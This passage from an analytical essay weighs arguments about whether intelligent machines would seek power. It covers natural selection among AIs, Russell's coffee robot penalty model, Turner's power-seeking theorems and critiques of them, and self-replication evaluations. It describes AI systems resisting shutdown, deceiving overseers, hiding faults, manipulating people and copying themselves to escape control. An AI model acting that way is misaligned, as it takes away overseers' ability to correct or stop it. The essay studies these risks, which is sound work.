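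But Hawkins also believes that people can overrule their old brains. Kirkus Reviews quotes his remark that the neocortex lets us devote our lives to philosophy or music "in defiance of the old brain's genetic urging" to fight rivals and chase sexual partners. If the neocortex is only a map, it's unclear what overrules these urges. Perhaps other inborn drives, such as curiosity, outweigh aggression, which would fit his theory. Or perhaps the neocortex acquires its own aims as it learns, in which case a machine built on the same plan might also come to overrule the motives its builders gave it. Byrnes found it remarkable that Hawkins could happily plan to thwart his own old brain and yet see no such danger in machines.

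### Selection among AI systems

Zador and LeCun assume that nothing like natural selection acts on AI. Hendrycks (2023), who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, argues the opposite in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, they must pass on their traits, and some traits must lead to more survival and reproduction than others. Things that aren't alive can meet these conditions. Companies offer different AI models, base new ones on old ones and drop those that lose customers.

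Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has all the first agent's options and some extra ones, so on average it will do better, and other companies will copy it or lose business. Deceptive machines would then spread even though nobody set out to build them. Hendrycks expects the same of agents that keep themselves running, and of agents so entangled in power grids or financial systems that people can't easily switch them off. Months without mistakes would tempt companies to drop human oversight for efficiency. All this could happen quickly, since a new generation of software could take minutes instead of decades. He concludes that selfish behaviour can arise without anyone designing it, which contradicts premise 3.

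"Selfish" has an unusual meaning here. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By that definition, an AI behaves selfishly if it helps people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand. Such an AI needn't want anything for itself. This definition makes Hendrycks's prediction easier to believe, but it also means much of the prediction could come true without any machine having a drive to dominate.

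Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders made most dogs meek and obedient by killing the aggressive ones or refusing to breed from them. Boudry and Friederich argue that selfishness tends to come from blind selection, in which no one chooses who reproduces. Hendrycks's conclusion follows only from blind selection, but Lewontin's conditions also cover deliberate selection.

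Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by this test AI systems are domesticated. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and made copies of itself.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Breeders also produced the American Bully XL dog, and an army could select its AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, a popular version of the paper, adds that thousands of years of breeding haven't removed the instinct for self-preservation from cattle and pigs, which fight fiercely if the slaughterer doesn't stun them first. Machines have no wild ancestors to inherit this instinct from, but AI developers share another of the breeder's problems. As Darwin wrote in a passage that the paper quotes, "Man can act only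 on external and visible characters". Developers select mainly on what they can see a model do, so they will keep a model that behaves well only while they are watching.

Boudry and Friederich reply that a system which hides its selfish aims must already have them, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is right, but developers still can't select against a trait they can't see, however it got there.

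Competition might also force builders to select for the wrong traits. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power both became safer in competitive markets, thanks partly to regulation and to customers who cared about safety. They concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and because even its engineers don't understand its inner workings. They compare those engineers to plant breeders before modern genetics, who sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. Customers also won't reliably weed out AI agents that quietly break the law, because a company using such an agent may profit while other people bear the harm, whereas airline passengers want safe planes because they would die in a crash themselves.

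Both sides agree that if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power and money, blind selection would take over and probably produce selfish systems. Hawkins also says that evolution needs self-replication. Boudry writes that he now takes evolutionary scenarios more seriously, while Friederich worries about them less, though he still fears other kinds of disaster. The domestication reply therefore works as long as people actually decide which systems get copied.

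### Motives learned from human writing

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, nearly all of which people wrote. Natural selection shaped those people, and their writing is full of ambition, jealousy and fear of death, so the model inherits something from evolution even if natural selection never shaped it directly. Zador and LeCun's article does not consider this indirect influence.

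To predict what a frightened character will do next, a model has to capture something about how frightened people behave. That doesn't make the model frightened, just as writing a convincing murderer doesn't make a novelist one. The same model can continue a tyrant's speech or a monk's diary. But some of what it has learned can appear in its output where nobody wants it. Boudry mentions chatbots that encouraged suicide or tried to entice journalists to leave their spouses, which no company would have built in on purpose.

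Whether imitating a motive amounts to having one depends on what the system does. Suppose a chatbot writes "please don't switch me off" because machines in stories often say so, and then does nothing more. It isn't pursuing survival in the sense given earlier, because it doesn't choose actions that would keep it running. If the same model controlled a company's computers and stayed in character, it might try to copy itself to another machine and look for another route if blocked. It would then be pursuing survival for as long as it kept up the role, and knowing that it was acting wouldn't help the engineers switch it off.

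Boudry and Friederich set a higher standard for real selfishness, which a system would meet if it understood its own situation and had its continued existence among its unconditional goals. They say that a chess program wants to win only figuratively, because its goal is narrow and conditional and the program has no understanding of itself. Most imitated motives would also fail this test, because a different prompt brings out a different character. Domination has to last, so a role that ends with the conversation won't sustain it. The worry is greater for agents that run for weeks, or if further training happens to make one role permanent.

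A defender of premise 2 can fairly add that human writing also contains much kindness and self-sacrifice, and that companies train their models further to play a helpful assistant. But this training may only make the other characters rarer, and we can't find out by asking the model. Pinker wrote in 2015 that if a robot asked, unprompted, why it had subjective experiences, he would take seriously the idea that any sufficiently complicated system of this kind is conscious. A language model might ask the question just because people do. Its statements that it has no ambitions are equally weak evidence, since training makes such statements more likely. Its behavior when it has the means to act is better evidence.

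### Who supplies the motives

Hawkins hopes that intelligent machines will build a habitat on Mars, and he accepts that they would need goals. In *A Thousand Brains* he remarks that nobody would want to send robot construction workers to Mars and find them lying around in the sun. He also said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that builders have to embed the learning system in something before it can act, and give the combined system some idea of dangers and of things it shouldn't do. Byrnes agreed with all of this in 2021, but objected that nobody knows how to do it reliably.

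Byrnes pictures the Mars robot as having two parts, a learned model of the world that proposes plans and a judge that approves or rejects them. He assumes that the judge is fairly simple code, because a judge that understood the world as well as the model does would need motives of its own, and the same problem would arise again. But the robot needs a lubricant for a gear, the gear for an oxygen machine and the oxygen machine for the colony, and simple code has no concept of a lubricant. The judge must start from the colony and work backwards, recording each thing as good because something already approved requires it, which produces a long list of approvals for things the judge doesn't understand.

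This arrangement can fail in two ways. First, the judge's rule may be wrong from the start. If a company puts a machine in charge and the rule counts only the share price, hacking the stock exchange scores as well as good management. Second, the approvals recorded along the way may drift from those the rule would give if it were applied to the real results. Byrnes thinks nobody should call the problem solvable until they have a better idea of the solution, though he doesn't claim that things will definitely go wrong.

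In *My "Thousand Brains" book review*, a discussion on Numenta's forum, one reader rejected the claim that motivation is an unsolved problem. The reader said motivation comes from the signals of reward and punishment that train the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. This explains how a brain comes to have motives, but a builder still has to decide what the machine should find rewarding. The brain is also an awkward model to copy, because its signals produced the drive for dominance that builders want to leave out.

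Another reader suggested to Byrnes that the judge could be a neural network trained to recognise good and bad plans, which would need no motives of its own. Byrnes was open to this but didn't know what examples could train such a network. Builders might also leave out rewards and use the world model only to answer questions. Byrnes was once enthusiastic about this idea but came to doubt it, because he thinks hard problems require a system to learn which lines of thought are worth pursuing, and that this learning needs some kind of reward. He also expected people to want robots that act.

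Byrnes's objection doesn't undermine premise 2, since he agrees that goals are separate from intelligence. But if they are separate, intelligence brings neither good goals nor bad ones. Builders have to put the good ones in, and they can't learn how from Hawkins's map.

### Drives and means

In these objections, the drive to dominate comes from competition, imitation or a builder's mistake, not from intelligence itself. A machine unaffected by any of the three could be extremely intelligent without wanting to rule anyone. So premise 2 holds if it claims only that intelligence need not bring such a drive, but it leaves open how likely builders are to produce a machine without one.

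The premise also doesn't cover what a machine might do in pursuit of some other goal. Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find novel means to a goal, and power is a means to many goals. Boudry and Friederich recognise this as a separate argument for expecting machines to seek power, one that doesn't depend on natural selection, but leave it outside the scope of their paper.

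## Whether most goals give a reason to seek power

A charity doesn't aim to rule anyone, but it gets more done with more money and influence. Critics of the argument from careful design think the same would be true of machines. If they are right, builders could leave out the drive to dominate and still end up with a machine that competes with them for control.

### Three claims in one thesis

Omohundro's 2008 prediction that machines would protect themselves and acquire resources also said they would improve themselves and try to keep their goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a general thesis in 2012. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he used it to argue that catastrophe is the default outcome of building machines far more intelligent than people, though the philosopher Dmitri Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that Bostrom hedged most of the steps.

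Bostrom starts from his orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine could have making paperclips as its only goal. Pinker makes much the same point when he separates being smart from wanting something, so the two sides agree on this starting premise.

Instrumental convergence is disputed. Bostrom lists five things that would help with a wide range of final goals: staying in existence, keeping one's goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and gaining resources. A machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi could calculate more with more computers, and none if someone unplugged it. Bostrom thinks such a machine might also treat people as possible threats and as raw material.

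Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these things because they would be useful. Gallow treats usefulness and pursuit as two separate claims, as does Thorstad (2026) in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Thorstad adds a third claim, that agents would pursue these things far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Power could be useful for most goals even if the systems people train don't seek it, and a system could seek some power without seeking enough to dominate anyone.

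### The coffee robot

Russell's robot from the Facebook exchange is the simplest case for the first claim. He placed it in a Markov decision process, a simplified world in which an agent collects rewards as its actions move it from state to state. The robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell pointed out that the best plan for fetching coffee includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the person would interfere.

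The mathematics is short. Let the coffee be worth *R*, and let *q* be the chance that someone switches the robot off before it delivers. If the robot leaves things alone, it can expect (1 − *q*)*R*. If it makes sure that nobody can switch it off, it can expect the full *R*, minus any penalty *c* that the builders have attached to doing so. Prevention pays when

*qR* > *c*.

Four cases show how the balance shifts:

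| Value of coffee (*R*) | Chance of switch-off (*q*) | Penalty (*c*) | Leave the switch alone | Prevent the switch-off | Better for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 | Prevent |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.95 | Leave alone |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 9.90 | 9.95 | Prevent |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Prevent |

The first row is Russell's robot. It gains only 0.01 by interfering, but that is enough for an agent that always chooses the higher number. In the second row, a small penalty stops it. LeCun had something like this in mind when he said that simple terms in the objective would easily avoid the behaviour, and in this case he is right. But the same penalty fails in the third row because the task is more valuable.

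The penalty also fails in the fourth row, where the owner has become more likely to use the switch. Owners use the switch when they think something has gone wrong, so a penalty that works on ordinary days may be too small at those times. The builders could make the penalty much larger, but they would also have to make it cover every way of preventing a switch-off, which is harder to design.

Russell's example shows that a machine can have a reason to protect itself without a survival instinct, but not that real machines will protect themselves, because Russell assumed that the button always works and gave the robot only one goal.

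### The replies of 2019

LeCun's first reply was that the robot's motive for self-preservation disappears once it has brought the coffee, so its owner can then turn it off. This follows from the formula, because after delivery the robot has nothing left to gain, so *R* is zero and even the tiniest penalty outweighs it. But people may well need to stop the robot before it delivers, for instance if it is about to run over the cat.

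Some jobs also never finish. Suppose the robot still has a hundred coffees to bring, each worth 1, and there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off for good before the first. Preventing the shutdown would then save one coffee on average, which is twenty times the penalty of 0.05. The stock-market agent from the start of the Facebook debate is permanently in this position, because there is always more money to make. LeCun's reply is therefore a good reason to give machines jobs that end, but it gives little reassurance about machines with open-ended jobs.

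The coffee robot partly supports LeCun's claim that instrumental goals are weak drives. Its motive to prevent a switch-off is worth *qR*, so it can never be stronger than the motive to fetch the coffee, and when *q* is 0.01 it is a hundred times weaker. But the motive must also be weaker than the penalty to keep the robot from acting on it, and nothing guarantees that it is. If the task is very valuable, even a weak motive derived from it can outweigh a hardwired rule whose builders set its weight too low.

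Zador questioned whether switching off the human was the best solution, since people might retaliate or build protector robots whose only job is to stop other robots from killing people. Let *r* be the chance that the robot's attempt fails and people switch it off as a result. With no penalty, the attempt is worth (1 − *r*)*R*, so it is worthwhile only when *r* is less than *q*, the chance that the robot would be stopped anyway. If *q* is 1%, an attack must succeed more than 99% of the time to be worthwhile. Few plans against alert opponents are that reliable, so Zador's reply is convincing for weak robots whose owners rarely interfere.

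The argument is less convincing when the owner is determined to use the switch. If *q* is close to 1, the robot is about to lose everything anyway, so even a poor chance of success is better than none. A more capable robot would also have a lower *r*, and it can choose the method with the least risk, which need not involve attacking anyone. Zador himself said that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable force field around its off-switch instead of killing people. Russell answered that people are also trying to avoid a robot nobody can switch off.

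Zador later compared killing people to solving *X* + *Y* = 4 with 642 and −638. He said it is a solution, but not a natural or likely one, and that people think of killing first because it is one of their own habits. That may be true of killing, but quieter ways of keeping control, such as hiding a fault from the owner, are less exotic. Russell also complained that Zador had changed the problem instead of finding an error in it. Russell is right about that too, though the change made the problem more realistic.

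### What Turner and colleagues proved

Russell designed his example to make a point, so it can't show how common such cases are. Soon after the Facebook exchange, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) presented a general proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, with a final version at a conference in 2021. They studied optimal policies, the rules of action that earn an agent the most possible reward in a Markov decision process, and asked what these policies tend to have in common when the rewards differ.

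They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure how much power a state gives an agent, they consider many reward functions, which are different ways of assigning rewards to states. They work out how well the agent could do from that state under each one, and then take the average. In simplified notation,

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − reward(*s*)].

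Here *V*(*s*) is the total reward the agent collects from state *s* onwards if it acts as well as possible. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. Turner and colleagues subtract the reward for *s* itself because the agent is already there and its choices can't affect that reward. The fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

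Suppose, in a simplified version of the paper's example, that an agent can either shut down permanently or stay on and then choose to remain forever in state A or state B. If the reward for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, shutting down gives the agent a power of 1/2, the average of a single random draw. Staying on gives it 2/3, the average of the better of two draws, because the agent can pick whichever state has the higher reward.

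These two figures depend on the rewards being random. Turner and colleagues use symmetry to remove that assumption. Any three different rewards, say 1, 2 and 3, can be assigned to shutdown, A and B in six ways. In two of them, shutdown gets the 3, so a patient agent shuts down. In the other four, A or B gets the 3, so the agent stays on.

Whatever the numbers, every arrangement in which shutdown beats A has a partner with those two rewards swapped, in which A beats shutdown. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote, which shutdown can never win. The more alternatives there are, the less often shutdown is best. With nine other places to settle, it is best in only one arrangement out of ten.

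In the video game Pac-Man, a player who dies is stuck on the game-over screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other situations. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour staying alive, including many unrelated to the game's score. In the theorem, "most goals" means most of these possible ways of assigning rewards, not most of the goals that people are likely to give a machine.

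The result also depends on patience, since an agent that cares only about the next reward has no such preference for keeping its options open. Optimal agents also don't always seek power. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where one path leads to three possible end states and the other leads more directly to two of the same three. The first path gives the agent more power (3/4 versus 2/3). But the first path is a detour unless the extra end state is the best one, so the second path is optimal for two-thirds of random rewards.

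Turner and colleagues say explicitly that their results do not prove that a superintelligent machine would seek power. They acknowledge that their agents act perfectly in a finite world they can see completely, whereas trained systems rarely act perfectly and usually see only part of their surroundings. They conjecture that very patient agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but they give no formal account of when seeking power takes it away from anyone else.

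### What is useful and what is worth pursuing

Gallow tests Bostrom's thesis with a different model, and his results are less alarming. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and grants Bostrom the assumption that its desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. He then asks which choices Sia would be more likely to make.

He points out that something can be useful to have but not worth trying to get. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. If Sia's only goal were to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, it would have no reason to hoard resources or invent new technology first, because that would delay the milk.

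People sometimes reply that acquiring power would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can call the drawbacks small without assuming something about Sia's desires. He is right about the coffee robot's penalty *c*, which depends on what the robot cares about and doesn't shrink with greater intelligence. But greater intelligence does lower *r*, the chance that an attempt fails, so the people he is answering are right about that drawback.

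Gallow proves that if Sia faces a single choice between two acts, random desires are exactly as likely to favour one as the other, even if only one brings resources. When there are more than two acts, Sia leans slightly towards those whose results are more certain. In one of his examples with three acts, the probabilities that random desires favour each act are 38%, 33% and 29%. This bias is mild and has no obvious connection with gaining resources or technology.

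A series of choices produces two more biases. In one of Gallow's examples, each day Sia can either take a prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Sia will probably wait on the first day, because the first prize is worth taking only if it is better than all the later ones. The same reasoning applies in Turner's tree. But a preference for having more choices later is different from a preference for survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again each time it survives. Random desires will more often favour playing, because more of the possible plans begin with it.

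Gallow also doubts that getting rid of people would give Sia more choices, since other agents tend to force us to make more decisions. Even a bias toward an outcome may not make that outcome likely. If someone asks you to pick a number between one and a billion, you are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but you probably won't choose either.

His remaining bias is towards keeping one's desires, which is the best supported item on Bostrom's list. Suppose that changing its desires would make Sia choose *a* over *b*. If it keeps them, it can still choose *a*, or choose *b* if it prefers *b*. Keeping them therefore tends to be the better choice.

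In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute that having a goal gives an agent a reason to preserve it. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal isn't failing to pursue a goal it has, because by then it no longer has that goal. If a coffee robot lets an engineer turn it into a tea robot, it isn't being irrational about coffee, because it no longer aims to make it.

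That may be a sound point about what rationality requires, but it doesn't settle how a machine will behave. If the robot compares its options by how much coffee each will produce, becoming a tea robot scores as badly as being switched off, and it will avoid both for the same reason. To apply the timing argument, builders would need a machine that doesn't judge changes to its future goals by its present ones. Convergence arguments also need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and Nate Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the existing accounts don't support the dangerous version of the thesis.

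Gallow's model also has a weakness. Because Sia's desires are random, it has preferences about everything, including its own methods, so it is as likely to dislike taking over as to like it. Russell's coffee robot cares about only one thing, so it has no reason not to press the button. Gallow deliberately allows for an agent that cares how it gets its results, and he is right that a real one might. But if builders give a machine a narrow objective and it ends up pursuing only that, Russell's example is the better guide.

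### From optimal agents to trained ones

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result beyond perfect decision-makers to procedures that people can redirect from one outcome to another by changing a setting, such as the reward function. This covers any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes, even one that picks good outcomes more often than bad ones but doesn't always pick the best. Gaining power puts more outcomes within reach, so more settings lead these procedures to seek it.

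Turner predicted in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that learned policies will tend to seek power "insofar as" they optimise the reward function that trained them. If a trained system is more like a bundle of habits than an optimiser, we can't use the theorem to predict what it will do. Turner's condition becomes easier to satisfy as developers build agents that plan towards goals over long periods.

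Even for a system that does optimise something, the theorem concerns how many possible rewards there are, not which ones training is likely to produce. Thorstad thinks this is a serious flaw. Suppose an agent values shutdown most. Most rearrangements of its values would make it avoid shutdown, but it acts on the values it has, so we should worry only if it could easily have ended up with different ones. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would make him prefer robbery, but that doesn't mean he nearly became a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her creates many more bad rearrangements without making him any more dangerous.

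His other objection is that the theorem can also be used to predict harmless behaviour. Suppose the single shutdown state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions will favour going there. Either builders could then make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland, which seems too easy, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

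The second answer is more plausible, and it damages the counting argument. It does less damage to Russell's argument, because his robot's reason for avoiding being switched off doesn't depend on the number of states. A robot in Dreamland can't fetch coffee, and for any goal that concerns the outside world, Dreamland is as useless as shutdown, however many states it contains. People mostly build machines to do things in the outside world, so the case for convergence is better when it starts from the goals people actually give machines than when it counts every mathematically possible goal.

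Designers also do not choose those goals at random. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the theorems leave out designers' choices, although we want to know what will happen given those choices. Turner and colleagues had already acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and replied only that this may be hard. The disagreement is therefore about how hard it is, which we cannot learn from a theorem about arrangements of rewards. Developers can get better evidence by testing how trained systems behave when someone tries to shut them down.

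### Wise enough to win, foolish enough to want to

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the standard argument for existential risk uses two notions of intelligence. The claim that machines could escape human control relies on general intelligence, the broad kind that people have, while the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal relies on instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at finding means to a given end. A being with general intelligence could presumably also ask whether its goal was worth pursuing. The conclusion doesn't follow if "intelligence" changes meaning between the two claims.

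Thorstad calls a version of this the wise fool problem. The machines in these arguments are clever enough to defeat humanity from a weak starting position, yet they can't represent or respond to the reasons against doing so. He also thinks reinforcement learning, the framework behind Turner's theorems, is too simple a model of such a mind. Psychologists use it to describe much of animal behavior, but it captures only part of human thought.

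Present language models give him some support. Russell imagined a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible, which gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad gave the same goal to GPT-4o, by then far from the best model available, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A model that can explain why a plan is wrong is unlikely to adopt it through a simple misunderstanding.

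But it is possible to understand an objection without acting on it. A swindler knows why his victims would object, and this helps him deceive them. Russell's robot doesn't misunderstand anything either. It could explain why people matter more than coffee and still press the button, because its objective includes only coffee. The charge of using two notions of intelligence is therefore a good answer to stories about machines that take instructions too literally, which Pinker also found absurd, but a weaker answer to a machine that understands what people want and pursues something else.

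If defenders of careful design argue that general intelligence would lead a machine to question bad goals and give them up, they imply that intelligence brings good motives. But when they defend premise 2, they deny that it brings any motives. Intelligence may bring good motives, but Pinker and Hawkins can't rely on that while also comparing intelligence to an encyclopedia or a map.

### How much power is enough

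The first claim, that power would be useful for most goals, holds up fairly well. The second, that trained systems will seek it, depends on how training turns out. Going from seeking power to seeking domination is a larger step still, and Thorstad's best example concerns that step. He has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want to be paid every month, but few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power but don't wipe out all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least modestly about people elsewhere.

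Turner's theorems don't cover this step. He counts an agent as seeking power whenever it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, and an agent that wants to save the whales or help humanity would do that too. Thorstad adds that avoiding shutdown explains why a machine already bent on takeover would be hard to stop, but not why it would want to take over.

The coffee robot example also suggests that a modest goal gives a robot very little reason to dominate anyone if the robot can almost certainly reach it anyway. Suppose the robot has already cut its chance of being switched off from 1% to 0.01%, perhaps by disabling a faulty timer. If a coffee is worth 1, ruling the world could add at most 0.0001 to the expected value. An attempted takeover with even a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing and getting the robot switched off would lower the expected value. Even a small penalty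 would be enough to remove the robot's remaining reason to seek power.

Open-ended goals don't have this limit. A machine designed to make as much money as possible, or to compute as many digits of pi as possible, can always use more resources. Its gains keep growing with its power, so a fixed penalty will eventually be too small to deter it. But a machine with such a goal may still face a high risk of failure, or give enough weight to something else to hold back. Thorstad's scruples about robbing banks work like a very large *c*, and this argument wouldn't apply to a machine with similar scruples, even if power were extremely useful to it.

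Human examples are less reassuring about machines whose scruples are missing or too weak. People who don't rob banks have consciences, but they also expect the police to catch them. Most states that leave their neighbours alone would face resistance if they attacked. A machine strong enough to dominate humanity would have less to fear from police or resistance, so its restraint would have to come mainly from what it cared about.

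Thorstad is right that nobody has shown a wide range of intelligent agents would go that far. But his main target, Joe Carlsmith's 2025 version of the risk argument, requires only that some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways. If one sufficiently capable machine could dominate us, the argument from careful design has to show that builders are unlikely to produce even one machine with an open-ended goal, the means to pursue it and too little concern for anything else.

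## What would have to be built into a dangerous machine

Premise 3 claims that a machine would be dangerous only if it had certain features, and that it would have them only if someone built them in. Critics of careful design mostly accept the first claim and have their own lists of such features. They dispute the second, and they doubt that builders would want to leave the features out.

### The features on each side's list

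In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) names three properties. A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, business strategy, hacking or persuasion. It engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model lets it predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it gained more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off.

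AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans in this sense but has no strategic awareness, because its model of the world contains only the board. A language model that writes a business plan on request may not be planning, because to plan it would have to choose its words in order to bring about some outcome.

Carlsmith deliberately set these conditions low, so some systems that meet all three would threaten nobody. He considers them closer to necessary than sufficient, and he doubts that any threshold is both. He doesn't require the machine to have one simple goal, to have the same goal in all circumstances, or to be able to modify itself, though people often assume these things. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the usual story of machines going rogue includes a step where the machine improves itself until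 it far surpasses people. Refuting that step would answer this version of the argument but not Carlsmith's.

Defenders of careful design emphasise other features. Hawkins names motives and self-replication. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) adds independence from human labour. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also lists deception, and treats autonomy as a necessary condition. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts don't agree on which combination of capabilities a system would need, or how much of each.

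Together, the lists contain about seven features: goals that persist, long-range planning, understanding of the machine's own situation, the ability to act in the world, access to resources, the ability to copy itself, and resistance to correction, including by deception.

### Which ones a machine could do without

A machine that set out to dominate people would need the first four features together, because its control would have to last and people would have to be unable to end it. It would stop halfway without a persistent goal, and it couldn't get past people who respond to what it does unless it could plan far ahead. A machine that grasped its situation only as well as AlphaGo does couldn't plan around an off-switch, because it would have no representation of one. A brilliant planner with no means of acting would need people to carry out its plans, though it might persuade them to.

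A dangerous machine would also need resources and some way to defeat correction, since a machine that people can still correct doesn't dominate anyone. But it could acquire both while operating, even if its builders supplied neither. It wouldn't need to copy itself. Copies would make it harder to switch off, but a single system would also be dangerous if people couldn't reach it or didn't dare to switch it off.

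A possible exception is what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls passive loss of control, as distinct from active loss of control. People come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they lose control without any system working against them. If they could no longer manage without the machines, that might count as domination even though no machine had planned it.

Carlsmith gives a reason to worry less about systems that don't seek power. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. Similarly, these systems can do harm only with the power they already have, and they won't fight to keep it when people step in. That makes it harder to see why people would fail to contain the problem, though dependence on the systems might make them reluctant to try.

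### Depending on people

Richards and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that someone builds a superintelligence, but point out that it would still need electricity, chips and raw materials, which people supply. Before it could do without people, someone would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centres, the laying of internet cables and the logistics that connect them. Robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. Richards and colleagues expect that a superintelligence would recognise its dependence and try to preserve humanity, much as we have reason to preserve the plants that make our oxygen.

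This is a strong argument against an early extinction, the claim it was meant to dispute, but a weaker one against domination. Medieval lords depended on serfs for their food and ruled them anyway. A machine that depends on people likewise has a reason to keep them alive and working, but not to leave them in charge.

The dependence gives people leverage if they can withhold their labour together. Richards and colleagues also see each step towards full automation as a point where people can intervene. A machine might get round this by manipulating people into building what it needs. Richards and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise manipulation by AI, as companies already train staff to recognise phishing emails. That would help against today's chatbots, but it is a weak defence against the superintelligence they assume.

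### Copying itself

Hawkins regards self-replication as the real danger. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said a self-replicating machine would have to mine its own materials, find its own energy and build factories that build more factories, and he thought nobody would manage this in the next hundred years. He added that a machine wouldn't really be self-replicating if people were involved anywhere, unless they had been duped into helping.

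But his main example of dangerous replication, the virus, doesn't meet this standard. A virus can't reproduce without the machinery of a cell it didn't build. Software that copied itself onto computers that people had built and powered would also depend on us, but it could still be very hard to get rid of.

Software that copies itself is also much closer to reality than Hawkins's factories. *RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, divided the process into parts, such as obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), getting computing power and keeping the copy running. It found that models passed tests of many of these parts but posed no credible threat at the time. They struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

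The AI Security Institute later reported how success rates changed on 11 of its 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

The AI Security Institute thought these models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the steps in order without anyone noticing. Its tests were simplified, and many used simulated payment processors and cloud providers. They also covered each part separately. The institute explains that a model that fails some of the parts probably can't replicate, but one that passes them all might still fail to complete the whole process. For example, a system with a 60% chance of passing each of four successive stages would complete all four only 13% of the time. The models were also weakest at the later stages.

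The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score on replication tests wouldn't mean that a model would try to copy itself spontaneously. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying there was "not yet evidence" of models doing so.

Air, Volkov and colleagues tested the whole process of hacking and self-replication in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). Success rose sharply between model generations, though the models were following instructions and the targets were deliberately weak. The newest models tested date from the spring of 2026, so the results may understate what the best systems can do now.

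### What builders would have to give up

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports growing evidence that AI systems have capabilities that could undermine human control. Current systems have used these capabilities in certain scenarios, but the capabilities remain too limited for a real loss of control. The table combines this assessment with the institute's tests and the measurements of task length described earlier. The judgments about what builders could leave out are based on each feature's purpose.

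| Feature | Why a builder might want it | Do systems of late 2026 show it? | Could a builder leave it out and keep the product's value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals that persist | A long job needs an agent that sticks to it | Yes, during a task; it is unclear whether any last beyond it | Not during the job, but afterwards yes |
| Long-range planning | Research and business projects take many steps | Partly: software tasks of about a work week, with weak judgment | Not in an agent that runs such projects |
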